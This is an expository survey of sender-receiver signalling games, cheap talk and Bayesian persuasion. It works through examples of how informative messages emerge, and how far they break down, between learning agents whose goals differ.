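# Emergent communication and persuasion between learning agents with divergent goals

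## What is a sender and receiver game, and what does it mean to learn one?

Emergent communication is the process by which agents that start without a shared language come to exchange informative messages through repeated interaction. An agent is anything that makes choices and gets a payoff from them, such as a person, an animal, or a computer program that adjusts its behaviour to increase its payoff. Economists, philosophers, biologists and machine-learning researchers all study this process with the same small model, the sender and receiver game. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver takes the action that determines both of their payoffs. The sender can influence that action only through its messages, and may prefer a different action from the one that is best for the receiver.

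Hiring is an everyday case. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco, which can give her one of two jobs. One job demands high ability, and the other suits someone of low ability because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability. Rayco initially considers high and low ability equally likely, hears what Sally chooses to say, and then assigns her a job.

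The *state* is the fact that the sender observes and the receiver does not, here Sally's ability. The *message* is what the sender transmits, and the *action* is what the receiver does. Each combination of state and action gives each party a payoff. In Farrell and Rabin's first example, if Sally has high ability and gets the demanding job, she earns 2 and Rayco earns 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she earns 1 and Rayco earns 3. Otherwise, both earn nothing. Sally has no reason to lie, because she also loses if Rayco gives her the wrong job.

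Each party follows a rule, which machine-learning researchers call a *policy*. The sender's policy gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver's policy gives the probability of each action after each message. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, writes the two as σ: S → Δ(M) and ρ: M → Δ(A), where S, M and A are the sets of states, messages and actions and Δ stands for the probability distributions over a set. The receiver's policy takes only the message as input, so anything the receiver finds out about the state from the sender comes from the message.

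### The game of David Lewis

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis simplified this situation into a game to see how a signal could have meaning by convention alone. In the smallest version, chance picks one of two equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of two messages, A or B. The receiver sees the message and takes one of two actions. Both earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not, so their interests are identical. Skyrms (2008) stresses in *Signals* that the messages have no intrinsic meaning, so nothing ties A to the first state rather than the second.

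Two pairs of policies win every time. The sender sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, or the reverse, and in both cases the receiver acts to match the state. Lewis called these signalling systems. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with Sally, who could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low and still end up in the right job, provided Rayco understood the code. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the value of the messages. Without them, the receiver can only guess and each party gets 0.5 on average, while a signalling system gives each of them 1.

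A *best response* is the policy that earns an agent the highest reward, given what the other agent does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither agent gains by changing alone. Both signalling systems are Nash equilibria. So is a much less useful outcome that game theorists call *babbling*, in which the sender picks its message without regard to the state and the receiver picks its action without regard to the message. Each then earns 0.5. The receiver would gain nothing by following random messages, and the sender would gain nothing by reporting the state to a receiver that ignores messages. Farrell and Rabin point out that a babbling equilibrium exists whenever sending a message has no direct effect on either agent's reward.

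A sender and receiver can be out of equilibrium even when the messages are fully informative. Skyrms describes a pair in which the sender uses a different message for each of the two states, but the receiver takes the wrong action every time. Both get a payoff of 0, and either could raise its payoff to 1 by reversing its own policy while the other's stayed the same. This possible improvement, called the agent's *deviation gain*, is 1 for each agent here and 0 for both at a Nash equilibrium.

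### How a message acquires a meaning

Listing the equilibria shows where behaviour could settle, but not how two agents that cannot confer would reach one of them. One way is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things, receives a *reward* (a number that reflects how well its choice turned out), and then makes rewarded choices more often. In a game, the reward is the agent's payoff.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyse a very simple learner of this kind in *Learning to signal*. The sender keeps one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each of the two messages, A and B. The receiver keeps one urn for each message, and each urn starts with one ball for each action. Each agent chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the state or message it observes. After a win, each agent puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. After a loss, each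 agent only puts its ball back.

Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to draw action 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for action 2 and one for action 1. If state 2 comes up again, the chance of a win is 11/18, up from one half. Although state 1 has not yet occurred, message A would now succeed there only one time in three, because the receiver has begun to treat A as a sign of state 2. B would still succeed there one time in two, so the chance win with A in state 2 gives B an advantage in state 1. Averaged over both states, the chance of success has risen only from 0.5 to about 0.514, but later wins build on this gain.

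This kind of learning needs *exploration*, random choices that let an agent find out how much reward each option brings. Drawing from urns provides it automatically, because balls are never removed and so even an unpopular option can still be drawn. Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the share of rounds won tends to 1. The agents settle on one of the two codes, each with probability one half. Babbling is still an equilibrium of the game, but it is unstable for these learners because a slight accidental link between state and message earns reward and so grows stronger.

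Barrett (2006) showed that the guarantee fails with more than two states, because the same learners can get stuck using one message for several states. In Barrett's simulations, 9.6 per cent of runs failed with three states and three messages, 21.9 per cent with four of each, and 59.4 per cent with eight of each. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) found that small groups of human players quickly developed conventions in Lewis's game, but did so less reliably when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

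Even agents with identical goals can fail to make full use of a channel. Garrido-Merchán concludes from this that if a training run ends with messages that no agent uses, the learning algorithm isn't necessarily broken, because it may have reached one of the game's equilibria.

### When the goals diverge

In Farrell and Rabin's second example, the demanding job now pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. Rayco's preferences stay the same. If any words would persuade Rayco that Sally has high ability, a low-ability Sally would now use them too.

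In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues give a version of this conflict with two states, two messages and two actions, as in Lewis's game. The state is High with probability 0.4 and Low with probability 0.6. The receiver still wants its action to match the state, but the sender prefers the action High in both states.

| State | Action High: sender, receiver | Action Low: sender, receiver |
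|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The two agents start in a signalling system, with A for High and B for Low. The receiver earns 1 and the sender earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. The sender can do better by sending A in both states. While the receiver still follows the code, this earns the sender 1, a deviation gain of 0.12, and cuts the receiver's earnings to 0.4. The receiver's best response is then to ignore the messages and always choose Low, which is right six times in ten and earns the receiver 0.6 and the sender 0.48. Both now earn less than under the honest code, and neither can restore it alone.

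A few false messages would not have caused this. Suppose the sender sends A in every High state and in a fraction *q* of Low states. After A, the probability that the state is High is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*q*), which stays above one half until *q* reaches two thirds. If the sender misreports half of the Low states, the receiver should therefore still follow the message, for an expected payoff of 0.7. But as long as the receiver keeps following, every further false A adds 0.2 to the sender's payoff, so the sender has no reason to stop at two thirds. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides by Wolitzky (2024), gives the general result: if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, no equilibrium with free messages is informative.

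How much a sender can credibly convey depends on how far its goals differ from the receiver's, and milder conflicts can still allow some communication. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* contains a three-state example in which the two parties agree about the best action in only one state. In equilibrium, the sender identifies that state and uses a single message for the other two. Because the receiver can't tell those two apart, it takes a compromise action, which gives the sender a payoff of 10 instead of 2 and the receiver 8 instead of 10.

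Agents that adapt do not always settle into an equilibrium, so the payoff table alone does not determine the outcome. Huttegger and colleagues describe a small population that plays the High and Low game. Everyone takes both roles, strategies with higher payoffs spread by imitation, and new strategies appear only rarely. The population spends 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly, which is not an equilibrium, and 19 per cent in Nash equilibria. Moving from babbling to honest signalling raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, while moving from honesty to exploitation adds only 0.12, so the first change takes hold more easily. The effect weakens as the population grows, and it may not hold for one sender and one receiver that each learn from their own rewards.

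### Free messages, costly messages and commitment

All the examples so far involve *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are not binding, cannot be verified and affect payoffs only through what the receiver does. A *costly signal* also reduces the sender's payoff directly, by an amount that depends on the state, which can make a false message not worth sending. For example, a qualification may be worth earning only for applicants who have the ability it is supposed to show. Under *commitment*, the sender fixes its signalling policy and the receiver learns that policy before chance draws the state. The sender can therefore commit to a rate of false messages that the receiver will still tolerate.

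### What "emergent" means

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for people like Sally and Rayco. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then judge whether to believe them, asking questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" In a simulation, agents can instead start with symbols that have no meaning or rules of use. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call such communication emergent because the meaning and rules develop as the agents play. The designer still chooses the set of symbols, the payoffs and the learning method, and training supplies the links from states to messages and from messages to actions.

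Freeborn, following Skyrms, measures that link as the information a message carries about a state, log₂ [P(state | message) / P(state)], which compares the state's probability after the message with its probability before. In Lewis's game, this is 0 bits before any learning and log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit once a signalling system is in place. A message can also lose the meaning it acquired through learning. In the High and Low game, message A carries about 1.3 bits about the High state under the honest code, but 0 bits once the sender transmits it in every state.

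It can be hard for an outsider to tell what an emergent message means. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2017 experiment in which two neural networks saw the same pair of photographs, drawn from about 500 categories of object. The sender knew which photograph was the target and transmitted one symbol, and both networks earned a reward if the receiver picked the target. The networks learned to succeed. A year later, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained networks on the same game and then tested them on patches of random noise. The networks did nearly as well as on photographs, so their symbols probably conveyed comparisons of shallow visual features rather than names for things like dogs and cars. Decoding such messages remains a research problem, as *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) illustrates.

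Agents with diverging goals can develop conventions that an analyst would overlook. In one game that biologists use, a child wants food whether or not it needs it, and can send a costly signal to a parent who prefers to give food only when the child needs it. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, agents trained by reinforcement learning on a game of this kind learned the rule "donate only if no signal", a strategy that earlier analyses had often omitted.

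## How much can a self-interested sender credibly say when talk is free?

In the High and Low game, the sender wants the same action whatever the truth, and free messages carry no information. Often, though, the sender's preferred action depends on the truth but is biased relative to the receiver's. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, gives the example of a stock analyst who, like the investor, wants the investor to sell on bad news and buy on good. The analyst also wants to stay on good terms with the firm, so the analyst wants the investor to hold the stock more than a well-informed investor would.

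The standard model of this situation comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its most widely used version, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action *a*, also a number. The payoffs are:

- receiver: −(*a* − θ)²
- sender: −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to be higher by *b*, a bias they both know. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it wanted. Neither loss depends directly on the message, so this is a game of cheap talk.

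The receiver's best response to a message is the average of the states in which the sender would send it, because the average minimises the expected squared error. If a message reveals only that the state lies between two values, the best response is the midpoint.

### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the sender reports the exact state and the receiver believes it. With a bias of 0.1, a sender that sees 0.4 wants the action 0.5 and can get it by reporting 0.5, which cuts its loss from 0.01 to zero. The sender has the same incentive to misreport at almost every other state, however small the bias is, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

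The receiver could try subtracting 0.1 from every report, but the sender would then add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin describe this spiral and explain why it doesn't make all talk worthless. The conclusion that it does depends on the assumption that a meaningful message must be precise. If the receiver distinguishes only a few broad possibilities, the sender may find every available exaggeration too large to be worth making.

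A similar effect can make full honesty an equilibrium when there are only a few states. Wolitzky considers the four states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the smallest possible lie is 1/4. With a bias of 3/16, the sender still gains by lying, because claiming 1/4 in state 0 misses its preferred action by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would miss by more than the truth does, so full honesty is an equilibrium. This matters for computer simulations, which usually replace the continuous range with a finite grid of states.

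### Why the sender can only name intervals

Between any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses in equilibrium, the sender prefers whichever is closer to θ + *b*, so it prefers the higher action exactly when θ + *b* is above the halfway point between them. The sender therefore induces the lower action only in states below a single cutoff and the higher action only in states above it. The same holds for every pair of actions, so the states that lead to any one action form an unbroken interval, and the sender in effect reports which interval the state is in, whatever words it uses.

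The actions also have to be at least 2*b* apart. At the cutoff, the sender's preferred action is the cutoff plus *b*, which is halfway between *a* and *a*′. The lower action is an average of states below the cutoff, so it can't be above the cutoff. It is therefore at least *b* below the halfway point, and the higher action is the same distance above it. Only a limited number of actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1.

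### How many intervals fit

Let the boundaries be θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1, where *N* is the number of intervals. At each inner boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the messages for the two neighbouring intervals. Otherwise, senders just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. The sender's preferred action at the boundary must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

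θₙ + *b* = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The sender can be more precise about low states because a low report conflicts with its incentive to exaggerate.

If the first interval has length θ₁, the lengths of all *N* intervals add up to *N*θ₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

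2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1,

and the largest *N* that satisfies this is the largest possible number of intervals. The boundaries are then

θₙ = *n*/*N* − 2*bn*(*N* − *n*).

With *b* = 0.1, two intervals fit but three do not, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 is below 1 and 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 is above it. The boundary is at 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the sender can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants the action 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers the lower action, while a sender at 0.35 wants 0.45 and prefers the higher one.

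The receiver's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, here (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Two vague messages reduce that loss by more than 60 per cent.

The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus *b*², so it is about 0.041 here and 0.093 under babbling. The receiver allows for the sender's bias, so the average action equals the average state, 0.5, and the sender does not gain from its bias on average. Crawford points out that both parties would do better if the sender could commit to telling the truth. In this example, the receiver's loss would then be zero and the sender's only 0.01.

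The formulas give the following results for other values of the bias.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Even with a bias of one hundredth of the range, the sender can distinguish at most seven intervals, and the top one covers about a quarter of all states.

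Once *b* reaches 1/4, the sender can convey nothing, even though both parties still want higher actions in higher states, because two intervals require 4*b* < 1. This limit is easiest to see in state 0, where the sender has the most reason to admit that the state is low. If one message revealed that the state was almost 0, the receiver would respond with an action close to 0, and the message for all the remaining states would lead to an action close to 0.5. With a bias of 1/4, the sender in state 0 wants 0.25, which is no closer to 0 than to 0.5. With a larger bias it prefers 0.5, as does the sender in every other state.

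This limit applies when the state is a single quantity. With two quantities, a sender can sometimes credibly compare them even if it could say nothing credible about either one alone. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy one, no matter which. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says which good the buyer would value more, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both claims are equally likely to produce a sale, so the seller has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to tell the truth either. Wolitzky warns that a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what it says.

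### Why there are several equilibria

Babbling is an equilibrium here whatever the bias, for the same reason as in Lewis's game, and the receiver chooses 0.5 after every message. There are usually other equilibria. Crawford and Sobel's main theorem is that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With *b* = 0.05, for example, the receiver loses 0.083 under babbling, 0.023 with two intervals split at 0.4, and 0.016 with three. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem stands.

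Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, distinguish this multiplicity of equilibria from the arbitrariness of words in Lewis's game, where either code leads to the same actions. Moving from an equilibrium with three intervals to one with two changes the actions, so predicting behaviour requires some reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

### Should we expect the most informative one?

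Crawford and Sobel favour the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties expect to do best in it before the sender learns the state. This is a natural choice if they can agree on a code in advance. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find the argument compelling, because the sender may prefer a different equilibrium once it learns the state. With a bias of 0.1, a sender at 0.4 gets the action it wants, 0.5, under babbling, but gets 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium. Every sender between 0.225 and 0.475 prefers babbling.

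Farrell and Rabin also reject the general rule that talk will convey as much as incentives allow. In their counterexample, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a well-paid manager who chooses between them. If she reveals the right task, Rayco hires her to do it, which pays her 2 and Rayco 5. If she reveals nothing and Rayco considers both tasks equally likely to be the right one, it makes her manager, and each earns 3. Full revelation is an equilibrium, but only if Rayco interprets every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find such an interpretation implausible between people who share a language.

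Their own approach is to ask whether a particular claim is credible. The listener checks whether the claim is *self-signalling*, meaning that the speaker would want it to be believed if it were true but not if it were false. Sally's claim to have high ability passes this test if she wants the job that suits her, but fails if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability.

Farrell used this test to rule out equilibria. An equilibrium fails if the sender could make some new claim that, if believed, would benefit it in exactly the states where the claim is true. With a bias of 0.1, babbling fails because the sender could say "the state is below 0.2". The receiver would respond with 0.1, and only a sender below 0.2 prefers that to 0.5. The two-interval equilibrium also fails. A sender could say "the state is above 0.63", the receiver would respond with about 0.82, and only senders above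 0.63 prefer that to what they already get. Chen and colleagues report that when this version of the model has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes the test. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, agrees with Rabin's objection that the test rules out too much.

Most of the other standard ways to narrow down equilibria in signalling games restrict what the receiver may infer from a message that the sender is never supposed to send. Sobel explains that these restrictions rule out no equilibria when messages are free. The sender can then use every message in any equilibrium, for example by choosing at random among several that mean the same thing, so no message is unexpected.

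Chen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they call *no incentive to separate*. The sender in the lowest state must do at least as well as it would if it could prove its state to the receiver. With a bias of 0.1, that sender wants the action 0.1. If it proved its state, the receiver would choose 0, giving the sender a loss of 0.01. Babbling gives it a loss of 0.16 and fails, while the two-interval equilibrium gives it a loss of 0.0025 and passes. In this model, an equilibrium passes exactly when its first interval is no longer than 4*b*. A longer first interval leaves room for an equilibrium with one more interval, so only the most informative equilibrium passes.

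The requirement is plausible because a sender that wants to exaggerate upwards should be able to admit that the state is the lowest one and be believed. Chen and colleagues support it further with two variants of the game. In one, there is a small chance that the sender is naively honest and a small chance that the receiver is naively trusting. In the other, the sender faces a small penalty for lying. As these chances or the penalty shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the requirement, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. The result for the lying penalty also requires that the receiver never respond to a higher message with a lower action.

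Gordon and colleagues similarly assume that messages have an agreed order and that both parties respect it. Repeatedly removing every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse then leaves only the most informative equilibrium. The parties also reach this equilibrium if they keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy. In it, the sender exaggerates by using only the highest messages available, and the receiver takes this into account.

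These arguments suit people who already share a language better than agents whose symbols start with no meaning or order. Results for learning programs conflict. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024), simulated pairs usually reach the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) proves that none of the interval equilibria is stable for its learning sender.

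Condorelli and Furlan note that human subjects in experiments commonly convey more than even the most informative equilibrium allows. Crawford favours an explanation in which people start from a message's literal meaning and work through only a few rounds of "what would she say if she expected me to believe her?" Someone who stops early will still tell, or believe, more of the truth than a fully strategic player would.

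## What does a sender gain by committing to a rule?

In the High and Low game, the sender could misreport up to two thirds of the Low states before the receiver had any reason to stop following its messages, but it could not commit to that limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a sender gains from commitment when the receiver knows the sender's policy and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

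Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions from a judge. Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* adapts it into a game about a recommendation letter. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) use the same game to test learning agents.

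### The recommendation letter

A professor knows whether a student is strong or weak, but a recruiter does not. One student in three is strong. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor earns 1 for any hire and 0 otherwise. If the recruiter thinks the student is strong with probability *p*, hiring earns the recruiter *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so the recruiter hires only if *p* is at least 1/2.

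With no letter, *p* stays at 1/3 and hiring would pay −1/3. The recruiter hires nobody, and both earn 0.

If the professor recommends exactly the strong students, *p* rises to 1 after a recommendation and falls to 0 without one. The recruiter hires the strong third of the students, and both earn 1/3 on average.

The professor can do better by also recommending a fraction *q* of the weak students. After a recommendation, the probability that the student is strong is then

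(1/3) / (1/3 + 2*q*/3) = 1/(1 + 2*q*),

which is at least 1/2 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. Up to that point, the professor earns 1/3 + 2*q*/3 and the recruiter earns 1/3 − 2*q*/3.

| Weak students recommended | *p* after a recommendation | Recruiter's response | Professor earns | Recruiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | hires | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a quarter | 2/3 | hires | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| half | 1/2 | hires | 2/3 | 0 |
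| three quarters | 2/5 | refuses | 0 | 0 |
| all | 1/3 | refuses | 0 | 0 |

The professor's best rule is therefore to recommend every strong student and half the weak ones. Out of three typical students, the recruiter hires the strong one and one of the two weak ones. The professor earns twice as much as with honest letters, and the recruiter earns no more than with no letters.

At exactly one half, the recruiter is indifferent between hiring and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by leaving a small margin. For example, if the professor recommends 45 per cent of the weak students, the recruiter strictly prefers to hire, and the professor earns about 0.63 and the recruiter about 0.03.

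### Why the rule works on a recruiter who knows it

The recruiter knows that only a third of the students are strong and knows the professor's rule, yet hires two thirds of them without making a mistake. After two thirds of the letters, the recruiter believes the student is strong with probability 1/2, and after the rest, with probability 0. These beliefs average to 1/3, the true share of strong students. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule sets no other limit, so a sender can produce any spread of beliefs whose average equals the receiver's initial belief, called the *prior*.

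The recruiter switches from refusing to hiring when their belief that a student is strong reaches 1/2. Raising the belief above 1/2 doesn't help the professor further, and lowering it to 0 does no harm, because the recruiter would already refuse at the prior of 1/3. The best rule therefore always leaves the recruiter with a belief of either 0 or 1/2. In general, under the best rule, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that this action is right. In this example, the recruiter is certain that a student without a recommendation is weak, because if the professor failed to recommend a strong student, recommending that student would lead to another hire and make the recommendation more convincing.

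The same reasoning can be shown on a graph of the professor's payoff against the recruiter's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the professor's signals leave the recruiter with a belief of either 0 or 1/2, the professor's average payoff lies on the straight line between the graph's points at those two beliefs. At a prior of *p*, the line's height is 2*p*, so a prior of 1/3 gives an average payoff of 2/3. In the courtroom example, where 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, the same formula gives a conviction rate of 60 per cent. For any payoffs, the sender's best average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Dughmi notes that full disclosure is best for the sender when both parties always earn the same, and silence is best when one party's gain is always the other's loss.

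When the sender can commit to a rule, closer interests can reduce communication, whereas in the previous section they allowed more of it. Suppose the recruiter loses only 2/3 instead of 1 by hiring a weak student. The recruiter now hires whenever they believe the student is strong with probability at least 2/5. This brings the recruiter's choices closer to what the professor wants, and the professor responds by recommending three quarters of the weak students instead of half.

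The rule depends on how the recruiter reasons. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people systematically depart from Bayes' rule, for instance by staying too close to their initial belief. A recruiter whose belief moves only nine tenths of the way from 1/3 to 1/2 ends up at about 0.48 and refuses to hire. To persuade this recruiter, the professor could recommend at most 46 per cent of the weak students. The calculation also assumes that the recruiter considers only the current letter. A recruiter who expects more letters might refuse to hire now to force greater honesty later.

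### The general problem

With more states and actions, the sender can find its best rule by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. Let p(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let s(θ, *a*) and r(θ, *a*) be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver when the receiver takes action *a*. The unknowns are the probabilities σ(*a* | θ) with which the sender recommends each action in each state. The sender maximises

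Σ_θ Σ_a p(θ) σ(*a* | θ) s(θ, *a*)

subject to

Σ_θ p(θ) σ(*a* | θ) [r(θ, *a*) − r(θ, *a*′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions *a* and *a*′.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state. The inequality is the *obedience constraint*, which requires that following recommendation *a* give the receiver at least as much expected utility as any other action *a*′, given the receiver's beliefs after the recommendation. The receiver's belief in state θ is then p(θ)σ(*a* | θ) divided by the total probability of that recommendation. This divisor is the same for every term, so it cancels and the constraint is linear.

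In the letter game, let *x* be the fraction of strong students whom the professor recommends. The constraint for "hire" is *x*/3 − 2*q*/3 ≥ 0, or *q* ≤ *x*/2. The constraint for "do not hire" then holds automatically. The professor maximises *x*/3 + 2*q*/3, which gives *x* = 1 and *q* = 1/2, as before.

In an example from Dughmi, revealing everything is worse for the sender than saying nothing. A company must hire one of an adviser's students, each equally likely to be weak, a short-term achiever or a long-term achiever. These types are worth 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 to the company. The adviser, who is soon up for tenure, earns 1 only if the company hires a short-term achiever. If the adviser says nothing, this happens a third of the time. If the adviser reveals every student's type and there are many students, it almost never happens, because the company can nearly always find a long-term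 achiever. The adviser's best rule is to recommend a random short-term achiever whenever there is one. The company follows the advice because the other students are worth only about 1 on average, and the adviser's payoff approaches 1 as the number of students grows.

The program becomes impractical when there are very many possible states. Here the state includes every student's type, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of students. Dughmi and Xu found an efficient method for students whose types are drawn independently from the same distribution. They also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can calculate the sender's exact best payoff when the distributions differ.

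### Why recommendations are enough

The linear program considers only messages that recommend an action, although a professor could write many kinds of letter. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain why this restriction doesn't reduce what the sender can achieve. Every message leads the receiver to some action, so the sender can replace it with a recommendation to take that action. Suppose the recruiter would hire after either "outstanding" or "very good". If the professor replaces both with "hire", the recruiter's new belief is an average of the two old ones. Hiring was the best response to each, so it is still the best response to the average, and both parties get the same payoffs as before.

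The same argument, a version of what economists call the revelation principle, applies to any number of messages. It assumes that the sender can use any signalling policy without penalty, that there is only one sender, and that the parties interact once. It concerns what a sender can achieve, not how easily a program can learn to achieve it. Lin and colleagues argue that learning agents do better with a richer set of messages.

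### What happens without commitment

Without commitment, communication fails in the letter game as it did in the High and Low game, because the professor always wants the recruiter to hire. If the recruiter trusted the letters to follow the best rule, the professor could recommend everyone and raise their own average payoff from 2/3 to 1. The letters would then carry no information, so the recruiter would stop hiring and both would earn 0.

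The professor therefore gains 2/3 from commitment and the recruiter gains nothing, although the recruiter would have gained 1/3 if the professor had committed to honesty. In the Crawford and Sobel game, by contrast, both parties gain from commitment, because the sender does best by committing to complete honesty.

Commitment also removes the babbling equilibrium, because the receiver knows the policy before any message arrives and the policy determines what each message means. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties can give the sender a higher payoff than commitment does. Even where commitment is unrealistic, a sender's payoff can therefore be compared with this upper limit, which is 2/3 here.

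### Can a sender really commit?

Bergemann and Morris call commitment a useful benchmark but accept that it may be a problematic assumption in many settings. Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that its justification varies greatly across applications.

Law or procedure can sometimes bind a sender to a rule. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they would disclose the rest without being required to. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results. A school can publish its grading policy. These methods help little with a private recommendation letter, because the recruiter never sees how the professor decided whom to recommend.

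Reputation is the most common defence of the assumption that a sender can commit. If a professor who writes recommendation letters every year recommended every student now, recruiters would hire fewer of the professor's students later. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, report that in models of reputation the sender gets the commitment payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions. Lin and colleagues object that reputation works only if recruiters who have dealt with the professor can tell later recruiters what happened. Otherwise the professor can announce one rule and follow another.

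Even with shared records, cheating is hard to detect. Half of the professor's successful candidates turn out to be weak if the professor follows the promised rule, and two thirds do if the professor recommends everyone. Recruiters would need records of about 90 hires to tell these rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, and more if the professor cheated less. The defence is more plausible for a sender like the ride-sharing platform in *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which knows where riders are and tries to influence many drivers. But the drivers would still have to pool their experience.

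Weaker monitoring can be enough for some sender payoffs. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that the receiver sees only how often the sender uses each message. If the professor must recommend exactly two thirds of all students, the best rule remains credible, because the professor benefits equally from every hire and so gains nothing by recommending a weak student in place of a strong one.

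A used-car dealer's best rule is not credible if the dealer earns 2 from any sale but values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad one at 0. Out of 100 cars, 30 are good, and the best rule is to pass all 30 along with 30 bad ones. The dealer can secretly fail the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. Buyers still see 60 passes, and the dealer keeps the 30 good cars. Lin and Liu show that no informative rule is credible in this case. A school that prefers placing able students would not gain from such a swap, so its best rule is credible.

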